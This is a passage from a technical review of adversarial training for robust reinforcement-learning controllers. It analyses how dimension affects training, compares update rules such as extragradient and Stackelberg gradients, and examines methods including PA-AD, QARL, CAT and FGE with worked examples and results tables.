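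The linear results suggest starting adversarial training from a controller that already copes with some disturbance, as Shi and colleagues did with their four-legged robot. They also suggest training the protagonist only briefly on each turn and keeping the adversary close to its best response. Tessler and colleagues got their best results with ten protagonist updates for each adversary update. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the linear results, because ten small updates to a neural network may be far from a full best response, and their adversary controlled only a limited share of the actions.

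## Why does training get harder as tasks grow in dimension?

A large number of variables doesn't by itself make a game hard. Control engineers can find the equilibrium of the linear-quadratic game by solving its Riccati equation, and the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables. Going from 11 variables to 111 multiplies the work by about a thousand, which is still a small computation. Even so, researchers often claim that adversarial training runs into more trouble in high-dimensional tasks. Reddi and colleagues write that the search for a saddle point can be prohibitive, especially in high-dimensional control, and Wu and colleagues make a similar claim about non-stationarity.

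The claim is also vague, because "dimension" can mean at least five things: the number of state variables, the number of action variables the protagonist controls, the number the adversary controls, the number of parameters in the policy networks, or the number of steps in an episode (the horizon). Most of these are usually larger for a humanoid robot than for a pendulum, so comparing the two doesn't show which kind of dimension makes training harder.

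### What each kind of dimension does

Exact methods need a value for every state. If an engineer rounds each reading to one of ten levels, Hopper's 11 readings give 10¹¹ states and Ant's 111 readings give 10¹¹¹. Neural networks avoid listing every state by treating similar states alike. But training visits only a tiny share of the possible states, and more state variables give an adversary more unfamiliar states to push the robot into.

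More readings also widen the gap between the effects of random noise and a deliberate attack on the sensors. Suppose a motor command is a weighted sum of n readings, with weights of equal size, and the adversary may shift each reading by up to ε. The worst attack shifts every reading in the harmful direction, so its effect grows in proportion to n. Random shifts partly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with √n. If the random shifts are uniform, the worst attack's effect is √(3n) times as large as their typical effect, which is about 6 times for 11 readings and 18 times for 111.

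The attacks in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* fit this pattern. Random shifts reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return by 34% on Hopper and only 7% on Ant, although the permitted shifts were twice as large on Ant. The strongest attack reduced the Hopper agent's return by 95% and made the Ant agent's return negative.

The number of joint actions is the number of actions available to the agent times the number available to the adversary. If each motor and each component of the adversary's force has five settings, Hopper has 5³ × 5² = 3,125 joint actions in every state, and Walker2d has 5⁶ × 5⁴, or about 9.8 million. Reddi and colleagues, like Pinto and colleagues before them, write that most exact methods take time exponential in the number of actions. This is too pessimistic if they are counting each player's possible actions, because linear programming can solve a matrix game in time polynomial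 in the size of its payoff table. The exponential growth comes from the number of motors and force components, since each new one makes the table five times larger.

Extra action variables can also make the adversary stronger. If a designer caps each component of a force at 1 N, a force with d components can reach √d N, and forces at different points on the body can work together. An adversary with d action variables has 2ᵈ extreme attacks, in which every variable is at its limit. The adversary on Hopper has 4 and the one on HalfCheetah has 64, but an adversary that shifts all of Ant's readings has about 2.6 × 10³³.

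The number of policy parameters matters because each player's gradient has one component per parameter, each with some sampling error. A single learner near the top of a smooth hill recovers from these errors because the slope leads it back. In the xy game, nothing leads the players back to equilibrium. If they play n separate xy games at once, and each gradient component has a random error with standard deviation s, every simultaneous step adds 2nη²s² to the expected squared distance from equilibrium. This is in addition to the outward drift that occurs even with exact gradients.

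The size of the sampling error depends on the number of actions and on the horizon. The simplest policy-gradient method records how far each random action was from the policy's average action, adds these deviations up over the episode, and multiplies the sum by the return R. With m action variables, T steps and action noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate of the gradient with respect to the average action has

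```
average squared length ≈ R²·m·T / σ²
```

if R is roughly constant. Most of this is noise, and it doubles when the number of motors or the length of the episode doubles. A critic reduces it by subtracting the expected return from R, so that only the surprise remains. An opponent that acts at random and keeps changing its policy makes the return harder to predict, so the critic removes less of the noise.

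A longer horizon also gives the adversary more chances to tip the robot over, and it needs to succeed only once. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step, the robot survives 500 steps 61% of the time and 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

### An argument for exponential failure

Kamalaruban and colleagues argue that the chance of ordinary training succeeding falls exponentially with the number of directions in which the return is badly shaped. They treat each direction as a separate game with one parameter per player. Training then succeeds only if the players start close enough to the equilibrium in every game.

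They don't calculate the probability, but it follows from their two-parameter example, θ²ω² − θω. In the limit of very small steps, players that start within a distance of 1 from the equilibrium keep circling it, and all others end up on a curve of bad stationary points. If the start is uniformly random in the square from −2 to 2, the probability of avoiding the curve is the area of the circle divided by the area of the square:

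```
one direction:    π·1² / 4²  = π/16  ≈ 0.196
ten directions:   (π/16)¹⁰   ≈ 0.000000085
```

With ten independent directions, only about 8.5 starts in 100 million avoid the trap in all of them.

The exact number is not reliable. Kamalaruban and colleagues' theorem covers only 31% of the starting points in the square, and if all the others succeeded, the probability of avoiding the trap in ten directions would be 2.5%. The result also depends on the size of the square, which they say they chose only for ease of presentation. If the players start between −0.7 and 0.7, they are always within a distance of 1, so they avoid the trap however many directions there are. If they start between −4 and 4, the probability is only 5% even for one direction. Neural networks usually start with small weights, but it is unclear what would count as small on this scale.

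A bigger problem is the assumption that the directions are independent. In a neural network, changing one weight alters the effect of others. As an extreme case, suppose each player has ten parameters, but the payoff depends only on the sum of each player's parameters divided by √10. The ten directions then behave like a single game. Ignoring the limits on individual parameters, about 31% of random starts avoid the trap, and adding more parameters hardly changes this. Dependence can also lower the chance of avoiding the trap. If each direction avoids it with probability 0.196, the probability that all ten do can be anywhere from 0 to 0.196, depending on how they are related.

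Training also counts as a failure in this argument if even one direction gets stuck. In ten separate copies of the game, about eight get stuck on average, and the protagonist loses 1/4 in each, so the typical total loss is about 2. That loss grows in proportion to the number of directions, not exponentially. A robot that falls slightly short of its best in many respects may still walk well.

If many directions are badly shaped, the exponential argument is hard to reconcile with experiments. Kamalaruban and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which gives each player about 5,100 parameters on Hopper. If one in a hundred of these belonged to an independent trap like the one in the example, the chance of avoiding every trap would be roughly 1 in 10³⁶. Yet gradient descent-ascent improved on ordinary training in most of Tessler and colleagues' tasks. Either independent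 traps are few in practice, or getting stuck in them often does little harm. Kamalaruban and colleagues compared update rules on eight simulated robots, from InvertedPendulum to Humanoid, but did not test the exponential prediction.

### Which player has the easier search?

Lee and Lee note that the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist. Adding motors can widen this gap. Suppose a robot stays upright only if all its motor commands are acceptable at once, and a random command is acceptable half the time. An untrained policy then keeps the robot upright 1 time in 8 with three motors and about 1 time in a million with 20, while the adversary needs to spoil only one command. Real robots can tolerate some bad commands, but an untrained robot still falls often, so early in training the adversary gets many examples of failure and the protagonist gets few examples of success.

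This imbalance also has causes other than size. Reddi and colleagues had to limit the adversary's force to 0.0005 on Acrobot, a small robot with two linked arms, because larger forces made the protagonist's policy collapse, but they allowed forces of 1.0 on Hopper, Walker and Cheetah. Forces on robots of different weights aren't directly comparable, but the robot that tolerated the least force was one of the smallest. They also found that the adversary could easily stop the protagonist from learning a pole-balancing task with only four state variables, because rewards in that task were rare.

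An adversary that distorts sensor readings can have the opposite problem, because it must choose a shift for every reading and its search gets harder as the number of readings grows. The adversary in Zhang, Cao and colleagues' humanoid experiments had even more to choose, since it could alter both the readings and the motor commands. They warn of a "weak adversary dilemma" in zero-sum training, in which the adversary may stop improving and the protagonist then overfits to its weak attacks.

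A larger robot can therefore make the adversary too strong or too weak, depending on where the adversary acts. It may be too strong if it only has to learn two force components, which may be much easier than learning to control a body with many joints. It may be too weak if it has to learn how to shift 111 readings or every pixel of an image, which may be much harder.

### Searching over actions instead of readings

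A false reading affects the environment only through the action the protagonist takes in response. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses this to shrink the adversary's search. Its method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), splits the adversary into two parts.

```
at each step:
    the director sees the true state and picks a direction
        in which to change the protagonist's action
    the actor finds the permitted false reading that moves
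        the action furthest in that direction
    the protagonist acts on the false reading
    the director receives the negative of the protagonist's reward
```

Only the director learns by reinforcement learning. The actor is an optimisation routine that uses the protagonist's network to calculate how changing the reading would change the action. In an Atari game, an adversary that learns to distort the image directly has to choose a change for every pixel, whereas the director chooses among at most 18 actions. In Hopper, the director chooses 3 values instead of 11.

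For tasks with finitely many states, an optimal director produces an optimal observation adversary, so the smaller search can still find the strongest attack. The proof assumes that the actor always finds the best false reading, which in practice it can only approximate. It also assumes that the protagonist chooses each action from the current reading alone. If the protagonist has a memory, a false reading can also affect its later actions. The director still has to learn from the full state, so PA-AD reduces the size of the adversary's output but not of its input. PA-AD also needs access to the protagonist's network, which is available during adversarial training but which an outside attacker may not have.

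The table compares PA-AD with direct search, in which a network learns to choose the distortion itself. Both attack an agent that has had no adversarial training, and a lower return means a stronger attack.

| Task | Observation | No attack | Direct search | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 4472 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 7117 | −660 | −356 |
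| Ant | 111 numbers | 5687 | −872 | −2580 |
| Boxing | image | 96 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | image | 21 | 20 | −21 |

Direct search did slightly better than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, clearly worse on Ant, and was almost useless on the two video games. In the games, PA-AD found very damaging attacks under the same tight limits on pixel changes and with the same number of training steps, so direct search had missed harmful distortions that existed. This is good evidence that an approximate best response can become much harder to find as the adversary's output grows in dimension. However, part of PA-AD's advantage may come from its use of the protagonist's network, not just from its smaller search.

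The difference matters for testing as well as training. The next table shows how Zhang, Chen and colleagues' most robust agents, trained by ATLA with memory and a penalty, performed against PA-AD. The last column gives the results for agents trained in the same alternating way, but against PA-AD.

| Task (readings) | ATLA agent, strongest earlier attack | ATLA agent, PA-AD | Agent trained against PA-AD, strongest attack |
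|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 1772 | 1232 | 1529 |
| Walker2d (17) | 3239 | 1224 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 4806 | 2576 | 3840 |
| Ant (111) | 3765 | 220 | 2986 |

Changing the attack lowered the ATLA agent's return by 30% on Hopper and by 94% on Ant. Much of the Ant agent's apparent robustness came from being tested with weak attacks. Training against PA-AD raised the worst return on Ant from 220 to 2986 and took fewer training steps than ATLA. The Ant robot, which has 111 readings, could thus become fairly robust once the adversary's search was manageable.

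### What do experiments show about dimension?

Larger robots are harder to train even without an adversary, so we need to know how much difficulty the adversary adds. Wu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison, though only on four tasks with 4 to 18 state variables. Every five rounds, they tested the current protagonist across a range of masses and frictions. They then calculated the average percentage fall in return from one test to the next. The table shows this average for SAC without an adversary and for RARL, with the standard error over five runs.

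| Task | State variables | Protagonist actions | Adversary actions | SAC | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 4 | 1 | 2 | 60.5 ± 53.8% | 56.4 ± 40.9% |
| Hopper | 14 | 4 | 4 | 33.4 ± 8.7% | 30.2 ± 11.7% |
| Walker | 18 | 6 | 4 | 3.4 ± 1.9% | 3.9 ± 2.1% |
| Cheetah | 18 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 ± 4.7% | 6.9 ± 2.9% |

The results don't support Wu and colleagues' statement that instability is worse in high-dimensional tasks, although a range of 4 to 18 state variables is too narrow to refute it. Training was least stable on the smallest task, and about as unstable without an adversary as with one. RARL was slightly less stable than SAC on the two largest tasks and slightly more stable on the other two, as the statement would predict, but the differences are well within the errors. Percentages also exaggerate instability where returns are close to zero, as they can be when rewards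 are rare.

Reddi and colleagues report that RARL settled on a poor policy in a larger task, where a four-legged robot with 80 state variables had to reach a goal in a maze while an adversary blew wind across part of the route. Their own method starts with an adversary that acts at random and gradually makes it more purposeful. Trained this way, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could withstand winds four times as strong as those in training. The adversary controlled only one number, the strength of the wind, so a large adversary action space can't explain why RARL failed. The 80 state variables didn't make the task impossible either, because the other method succeeded on the same robot.

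Zhang, Cao and colleagues' humanoid walked better on real terrain after adversarial training, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim. But the protagonist started from a policy that could already walk, and training penalized the adversary for every attack, so the result doesn't show that plain RARL would work on a humanoid.

Competitive games also suggest that dimension alone is not the obstacle. Lee and Lee mention them among the complex, high-dimensional environments where reinforcement learning performs well, and an agent that learns by playing copies of itself also trains in a two-player game. In most such games, however, the two sides have similar abilities and a fair chance of winning, whereas a robot and an adversary that pushes it have different actions, and one may have a much easier task.

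Equal training budgets make the comparison between small and large tasks harder to interpret. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps on each task, for InvertedPendulum and Humanoid alike. Reddi and colleagues used 200 rounds, with five episodes per player in each round, whatever the size of the robot. If a larger robot needs more training, its protagonist will be less well trained at the end, and its adversary will be further from a best response. The results may then look like a failure of adversarial training when both players only needed more time.

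None of these experiments changes dimension alone. Researchers could do so by dividing a swimming robot's body into more and more links while keeping its length and mass the same, or by letting the adversary push at more points without increasing the total force. Either way, they would also need to train the robot without an adversary at each dimension, and train the higher-dimensional versions long enough for their returns to level off.

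## Which update rules make the game converge?

In the xy game, gradient descent-ascent spirals outwards because each player responds to its opponent's current position, which is about to change. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich developed in 1976, makes each player respond to an estimate of its opponent's next position.

```
look ahead:   x′ = x + η·y          y′ = y − η·x
step:         x_new = x + η·y′      y_new = y − η·x′
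```

The players take a trial step, calculate the gradients there, then return to where they started and take the real step with those gradients. Substituting the first line into the second gives x_new = (1 − η²)x + ηy and y_new = (1 − η²)y − ηx, so

```
x_new² + y_new² = (1 − η² + η⁴)·(x² + y²)
```

The factor is below 1 whenever η is below 1, so the spiral turns inwards. With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium falls to about 61% of its starting value in 100 steps, whereas simultaneous updates increase it to 164%. The best step size is about 0.71, which removes a quarter of the squared distance at each step. Each step needs a second gradient, which in reinforcement learning usually means a second batch of episodes.

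Extragradient stops the players from circling the equilibrium, but they can still get stuck at points that aren't equilibria. In the game θ²ω² − θω, both gradients are zero on the curve θω = 1/2, so the trial step doesn't move the players. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that, with very small steps, extragradient follows the same path as gradient descent-ascent and gets stuck on the same curve. In their simulations, it tended to do better only when the players started close to the equilibrium.

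### The last policy and the average policy

On xy, extragradient converges in the last iterate, meaning that the players' current positions approach the equilibrium. Many guarantees cover only the average iterate, the mean of all positions so far. Suppose a protagonist in the game of strides and pushes takes only long strides in a quarter of the training rounds and only short ones in the rest. Its average policy guarantees 1.5, but its final policy guarantees either 0 or 1. To use the average policy with neural networks, an engineer would have to store many snapshots and pick one at random for each episode.

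Average-iterate proofs often use regret, which is how much more the protagonist would have earned in total by playing the best single policy against the same sequence of adversaries. So and colleagues adapt a proof from Orabona's 2019 introduction to online learning, in which the adversary plays an exact best response ν_t to each policy μ_t. With μ̄ and ν̄ as the averages over T rounds, the argument is

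```
min over ν of J(μ̄, ν)  ≥  average of J(μ_t, ν_t)
                        =  max over μ of [average of J(μ, ν_t)] − regret/T
                        ≥  max over μ of J(μ, ν̄) − regret/T
```

The first line requires the payoff to be concave in the protagonist's policy, and the last line requires it to be convex in the adversary's. Against any adversary, the protagonist has a policy that earns at least the value of the game, so μ̄ guarantees at least that value minus regret/T. If regret grows as √T, this shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

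### Games small enough for a table

A tabular Markov game has few enough states and actions for each policy to be a table, with one probability for every action in every state. If episodes in such a game can start in any state, a pair of policies that neither player can improve by a small change is a Nash equilibrium. When the adversary is fixed and the protagonist's policy is not a best response, some action in some state leads to a higher return than the policy gets there on average. Because episodes can start in that state, moving a little probability to that action raises the return, so the gradient can't vanish. The same argument applies to the adversary.

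The learners can still circle, because the game of strides and pushes is itself tabular. One way to address this is to let the adversary learn much faster than the protagonist. If the adversary always plays its best response in that game, the protagonist's gradient is −2 when it takes the long stride more than a quarter of the time and +2 when it does so less often. With a step size of 0.01, the probability of a long stride changes by 0.02 per update and ends up within 0.02 of the equilibrium, so the protagonist guarantees at least 1.46. The adversary never settles on one push, but this doesn't matter because the engineers discard it.

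Another cure solves the game state by state:

```
keep an estimate V(s) of the value of every state
repeat:
    in each state, build a payoff table: reward + γ·(expected V of the next state)
    solve that table as a one-step game, for instance by extragradient
    set V(s) to the value of the one-step game
```

If each entry of a payoff table changes by at most ε, the table's value also changes by at most ε, so every round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Littman's minimax-Q learns the same kind of table from experience.

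An entropy bonus speeds up the inner problem. A simple stand-in for entropy in the xy game is to penalise each player by τ/2 times the square of its own number. With τ = 0.1, gradient descent-ascent now converges, but even at the best step size it removes only 1% of the squared distance to the equilibrium per step. Extragradient can use a step size of 0.5 and removes about 30% per step.

The entropy bonus also moves the equilibrium. In the game of strides and pushes, a temperature of 0.1 lowers what the protagonist can guarantee from 1.5 to about 1.495, and a temperature of 1 lowers it to 1.24. The bonus therefore has to be small by the end of training.

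Deep networks break most of the assumptions behind these results. The return is not concave in the protagonist's weights or convex in the adversary's. One weight affects the actions in many states, so improving the policy in one state may make it worse in another, and the gradient can vanish at a policy that is not a best response. Gradients and best responses are only estimates, and some networks can represent only deterministic policies. The methods below use ideas from the theory, but none keeps its convergence guarantee when the players are deep networks.

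### Adding noise to the updates

Kamalaruban and colleagues try to recover the missing structure by searching for a probability distribution over each player's parameters. The expected payoff is linear in each distribution, as it is in the mixing probabilities of a one-step game. Nobody can store a distribution over thousands of weights, but Langevin dynamics can draw samples from one by adding random noise to gradient steps. Their method, MixedNE-LD, works as follows:

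```
repeat:
    copy both players' parameters
    repeat K times:
        move each copy along its own gradient, with the opponent
            frozen at its original parameters, and add random noise
        update a running average of each copy
    move the original parameters most of the way to the averages
```

In the robot experiments, K rises slowly from 1 to at most 15 and the noise fades. Training produces one averaged set of weights per player, so the final protagonist is a single deterministic policy. Kamalaruban and colleagues say they wanted a more stable training algorithm, not a better definition of a solution.

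Their theorem covers players that start on the bad curve. After two noisy steps, the expected product θω has fallen from 1/2 to

```
1/2 − 4η²·(η·(θ² + ω²) + 14η²)
```

They describe this as getting closer to the equilibrium at (0, 0), but the product is also zero at (2, 0), and the same noise raises the expected squared distance from the equilibrium by at least 8η. From (1.46, 0.34) with η = 0.1, the expected product falls to about 0.485 while the expected squared distance rises from 2.25 to at least 3.05. Like the proof, this calculation ignores the limits on θ and ω. The method did escape the curve in their simulations, but it gave each player 50 steps per round against a frozen opponent. A protagonist with a frozen opponent can climb out of its valley after any small disturbance, so the longer turns may explain part of the escape.

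The robot experiments combined DDPG with Tessler and colleagues' mixture adversary at δ = 0.1, and compared MixedNE-LD with gradient descent-ascent and a version of extragradient on eight tasks, with five seeds each. Agents trained with MixedNE-LD generally kept more of their return when masses and frictions changed, and they did well on InvertedPendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. With TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses two critics, MixedNE-LD also beat SAC without an adversary on every task except Walker.

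The comparison gives the new method two advantages. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried 24 combinations of noise settings for it on each task but only 6 settings for each rival, and it could make up to 15 times as many gradient steps per update. More importantly, when they removed the adversary and kept the parameter noise, with K = 1, the resulting policies were at least about as robust as those from the two rival adversarial methods. Noise may therefore make a policy robust whether or not it helps the game converge.

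### Anticipating the adversary's reply

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and a follower replies. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, make the protagonist the leader, because engineers fix its policy before it meets the disturbances. The double loop for linear systems waits for the adversary to reply before each protagonist step. Here the protagonist instead calculates how the reply would change:

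```
total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (dω*/dθ)·∂J/∂ω
```

where ω\*(θ) is the adversary's best response. Take the payoff θ² − 5θω + ω², for which ω\* = 2.5θ. The ordinary gradient is 2θ − 5ω, which pushes the protagonist away from zero when ω = 0. The total gradient is (2θ − 5ω) + 2.5·(2ω − 5θ) = −10.5θ, which leads back to zero wherever the adversary is.

Calculating dω\*/dθ requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the adversary's parameters. Huang and colleagues add a constant λ to its diagonal so that the inverse exists. On xy, where the second derivative is zero, the protagonist then moves in the direction y − x/λ, and the −x/λ term acts like friction. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 4.6% per step in the long run. As λ grows, the rule approaches the ordinary policy gradient. The number of entries in the matrix is the square of the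 number of parameters, so an adversary with 5,100 weights needs 26 million entries, all estimated from noisy episodes. Huang and colleagues left faster approximations to later work.

They also changed what the adversary wants:

```
adversary maximises:  −α·(protagonist's return) + (1 − α)·(best achievable return)
```

A third agent, the oracle, trains in the adversary's current environment to estimate the best achievable return. The game is zero-sum at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the adversary looks for environments where the protagonist falls far short of the best achievable return, so it has no reason to make the task impossible.

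In one driving experiment, the protagonist had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled another car. In the zero-sum game with three adversary updates per protagonist update, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With the new objective and the Stackelberg update, the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight into the far lane. The objective and the update rule changed together, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

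The second experiment better separates the effect of the update rule from that of the objective. In a simulated lunar lander, engine commands arrived up to 10 steps late. Huang and colleagues compared the Stackelberg update with gradient descent-ascent at update ratios of 1:1 and 1:3, using the same objective with α = 0.5 and five seeds. The Stackelberg update made training steadier and the results less variable. But when they set α to 1, which makes the game zero-sum, it still produced overly cautious policies. Their method also outperformed LOLA, an earlier method in which a player anticipates only its opponent's next gradient step. However, they ran LOLA on the zero-sum game, so this comparison again mixes the two changes.

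### When both players anticipate

Only the protagonist looks ahead in the Stackelberg update. Yu, Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Game-theoretic Approach*, use competitive mirror descent, in which both players do. At each step, the players solve a small local game that approximates the real one. For xy, the protagonist picks a change a to raise, and the adversary picks a change b to lower,

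```
(x + a)·(y + b) − a²/(2η) + b²/(2η)
```

The squares penalise large moves. The solution is x_new = (x + ηy)/(1 + η²) and y_new = (y − ηx)/(1 + η²), which divides the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². The players therefore converge at any step size, whereas extragradient diverges at step sizes above 1. The method works so well here because xy has exactly the form of the local game. For other payoffs, the local game is a good approximation only for small moves.

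The "mirror" part replaces the squares with a measure of distance suited to each player's constraints, which keeps every update inside the permitted set. Solving the local game requires the two gradients and a measure of how each player's gradient changes when the other moves. Yu and colleagues show how to estimate this change from the same episodes, by multiplying the return by two sums of random deviations, one from each player's actions. The estimate is noisy. If the return is roughly constant, the estimate's average squared size grows with the square of the episode length, whereas that of an ordinary gradient estimate grows in proportion to the length.

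Yu and colleagues tested competitive mirror descent on a linear system with two state variables, position and speed, using 15-step episodes. It stayed stable at larger step sizes and converged faster than projected gradient descent-ascent and a nested scheme with 50 inner steps, both of which diverged at step sizes above 10⁻⁵. The protagonist's policy had only two learned parameters, and the researchers left high-dimensional control for future work.

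They also require Q − LᵀRʷL to be positive definite, which limits how strongly the adversary may react to the state. In the one-state example where alternating training was unstable, the equilibrium violates this condition, because 1 − 2.0736 × 0.8834² is about −0.62. The condition would therefore rule out the equilibrium as well as the runaway adversary.

### One value function for both players

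Plaksin and Kalev (2024), in *Zero-sum Positional Differential Games As A Framework For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, address the order-of-play problem at the level of single actions. Under Isaacs's condition, neither player in a continuous-time game gains at any moment by seeing the other's action first. The condition holds, for example, when the two players' actions have separate effects that add up. If a motor and a gust of wind push on the same cart, and the reward does not depend on a combination of the two, the best motor command is the same whatever the gust is. The condition fails in the steering example with a post ahead, because the reward |u| depends on whether the two steering commands reinforce or cancel each other.

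Without Isaacs's condition, a critic may need separate value functions for when the protagonist commits first and when the adversary does. Plaksin and Kalev prove that under this condition a single function approximately solves both problems. Their Isaacs Deep Q-Network algorithms therefore train one shared critic, and they report that these algorithms did better than other robust and multi-agent methods. The theorem concerns the values of actions and doesn't make the return concave or convex in a network's weights, so training can still oscillate.

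### Remembering earlier attacks

Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), a 2026 method from So and colleagues, is for tasks where the only goal is to stay out of unsafe states. The adversary picks the starting conditions and physical constants once per episode. FGE first has to avoid infeasible settings, where no policy can stay safe and all do equally badly. Its simulators are deterministic, so one safe episode proves that a setting is feasible, while a failure may only mean that the policy is still poor. FGE trains a classifier on both kinds of evidence but gives extra weight to the proven successes.

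```
repeat:
    run episodes, drawing each setting from one of three sources:
        88%  settings that the classifier rates infeasible (exploration)
        10%  settings from a buffer of earlier attacks (rehearsal)
         2%  the original distribution
    update the protagonist with PPO
    add newly solved settings to the feasible set and retrain the classifier
    add to the buffer the feasible setting on which
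        the current policy is most likely to fail
```

The regret argument is the reason for using a rehearsal buffer. A protagonist that trains against all past attacks, and changes only a little each round, doesn't swing back and forth in response to the latest attack. In the game with payoff xy, where x and y are both between −1 and 1, this rule brought the protagonist's current position to the equilibrium, although the proof covers only averages over rounds.

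The proof also matches FGE less closely than So and colleagues' discussion suggests. They acknowledge that deep networks violate the proof's assumptions about the payoff and exact best responses. But the proof also assumes a penalty that grows as √t and is centred on a fixed point, whereas their derivation of the practical update uses one that grows as t and is centred on the current policy. FGE also draws only a tenth of its training episodes from the buffer.

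So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other methods on tasks that included driving, Hopper, HalfCheetah and formation flying, using three seeds. On hard settings, FGE covered over 50% more than the best existing method. The RARL baseline, whose adversary chose the settings instead of pushing at every step, came second on hard settings in three of five tasks. It also failed on more of the settings that plain random training could handle than any other method did, which So and colleagues attributed to unstable training. All these figures count a setting as feasible only if at least one tested method solved it, so FGE's near-perfect coverage leaves out any solvable settings that every method missed, and nobody knows how many there are.

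So and colleagues also tested FGE with parts removed. Without exploration, it solved far fewer hard settings on the driving task. Without rehearsal on the buffer of past attacks, the number of hard settings solved fell less, but the policy failed on more of the easy ones, and training became unstable on a simple test game. Exploration seems to produce most of the gain in coverage, while rehearsal seems to keep training stable.

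## Does limiting the adversary or steadying the value estimates help?

Researchers have also tried to stabilise adversarial training without changing the players' gradient updates. Some methods limit the adversary so that the protagonist has a chance to keep up. Others improve the critics so that each player learns from less noisy estimates of the return.

### An adversary that makes mistakes

Quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), the method of Reddi and colleagues, weakens the adversary by making its choices partly random. It borrows from economics the idea of a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In such an equilibrium each player usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and picks an action less often the more it costs. QARL gets this behaviour by adding an entropy bonus for each player:

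```
max over μ, min over ν, of   J(μ, ν) + β·entropy(μ) − α·entropy(ν)

adversary's probability of action a  ∝  exp(−(return after a) / α)
```

The temperature α sets how random the adversary's actions are. As α grows without limit, the adversary acts at random, regardless of the return. As α approaches zero, it always picks the most harmful action, as in RARL.

A higher temperature also makes the adversary's reply change less abruptly. In the game of strides and pushes, the equilibrium protagonist takes the long stride a quarter of the time. If it raises that share from 20% to 30%, a fully rational adversary switches from always pushing from behind to always pushing from the front. With α = 1, the adversary still pushes from behind 45% of the time, down from 55%, so the protagonist has a much steadier opponent to learn from.

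However, training against a random adversary can leave the protagonist open to exploitation. If the adversary chooses its move by coin toss, both strides earn 1.5 on average, and the protagonist may settle on always taking the long one. A rational adversary would then hold the protagonist's payoff to zero. QARL therefore lowers α during training.

The schedule depends on how well the protagonist is doing. In each round, the program draws several temperatures from a probability distribution and trains both players at each of them. It then shifts the distribution by solving

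```
minimise      the distance from the distribution of α to a target close to zero
subject to    expected return ≥ ξ
              distance from the previous distribution ≤ 0.5
```

where distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the return falls below the threshold ξ, the program keeps the temperature where it is or raises it again. The limit on each shift also matters. When Reddi and colleagues made it too tight, the adversary was still partly random at the end of training. When they made it too loose, the adversary changed faster than the protagonist could adapt.

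Two settings make the method less gradual than it sounds. The threshold was only 5 or 10 on most tasks, including a walking task on which trained policies earn about 250, so it prevents a total collapse but doesn't require a good policy. The temperature starts with a mean of about 0.05 and ends near 0.001. In the stride game, an adversary at 0.05 would already push from the front 98% of the time against a protagonist that takes long strides 30% of the time. On a robot, an adversary at 0.05 pushes nearly at random only if different pushes reduce the return by nearly the same amount.

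### How much did QARL improve?

Reddi and colleagues compared six methods on 15 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. They measured performance with a retrained-adversary test and measured robustness by varying properties such as mass and friction, with no adversary present. The table gives each method's average change relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
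|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Langevin training | −16.6% | +20.0% |

QARL is the only adversarial method here that didn't lower performance, and its gain in robustness is more than twice the next best. The most informative comparison is with the force curriculum, which applies QARL's automatic schedule to the cap on the adversary's force, starting near zero. It did worse than plain RARL on both measures, which suggests that a strong but clumsy adversary is a better early opponent than a weak but clever one. The maze task was an exception. There, the force curriculum was the only method besides QARL that sometimes coped with winds stronger than those in training.

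None of the baselines trained with purely random pushes. QARL's protagonist may face many of these early in training, and in other experiments random forces alone provided much of the benefit of an adversary. A run that kept the adversary random throughout would show how much the later, more rational stage adds.

If the percentages are averages of each task's percentage change, one task with a low baseline can dominate them. A rise from 10 to 100 on a single task is a 900% increase, which adds 60 percentage points to an average over 15 tasks. It is also unclear whether the performance column shows returns against the retrained adversary or without an adversary, because the text describes the retrained-adversary test but then discusses the baselines' "nominal performance".

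### Schedules that ignore the return

Curriculum adversarial training (CAT), which Sheng, Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2022, raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. In the version that Reddi and colleagues tested, the adversary's budget is zero for the first 40 of 200 rounds, then rises linearly to its full value at round 160. The schedule is the same however quickly the protagonist learns.

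CAT's poor results don't show that fixed timetables are worse, because its adversary differs in other ways too. It acts through the protagonist's own motors instead of pushing on the body, and it chooses its actions by search instead of with a neural network, taking up to 25 gradient-descent steps at each time step to find a harmful one. A fair test of the timetable would use the same adversary for CAT and QARL.

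Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, adapt the budget to the two players' actions. Their method, A2P, starts from the mixture adversary of Tessler and colleagues, with ε as the adversary's share of the command. In their first experiments, a fixed ε of 0.2 clearly reduced nominal performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while 0.01 preserved it. But in most tasks the policies trained at 0.2 kept more of their return when masses changed. A2P tries to avoid this choice by updating ε during training:

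```
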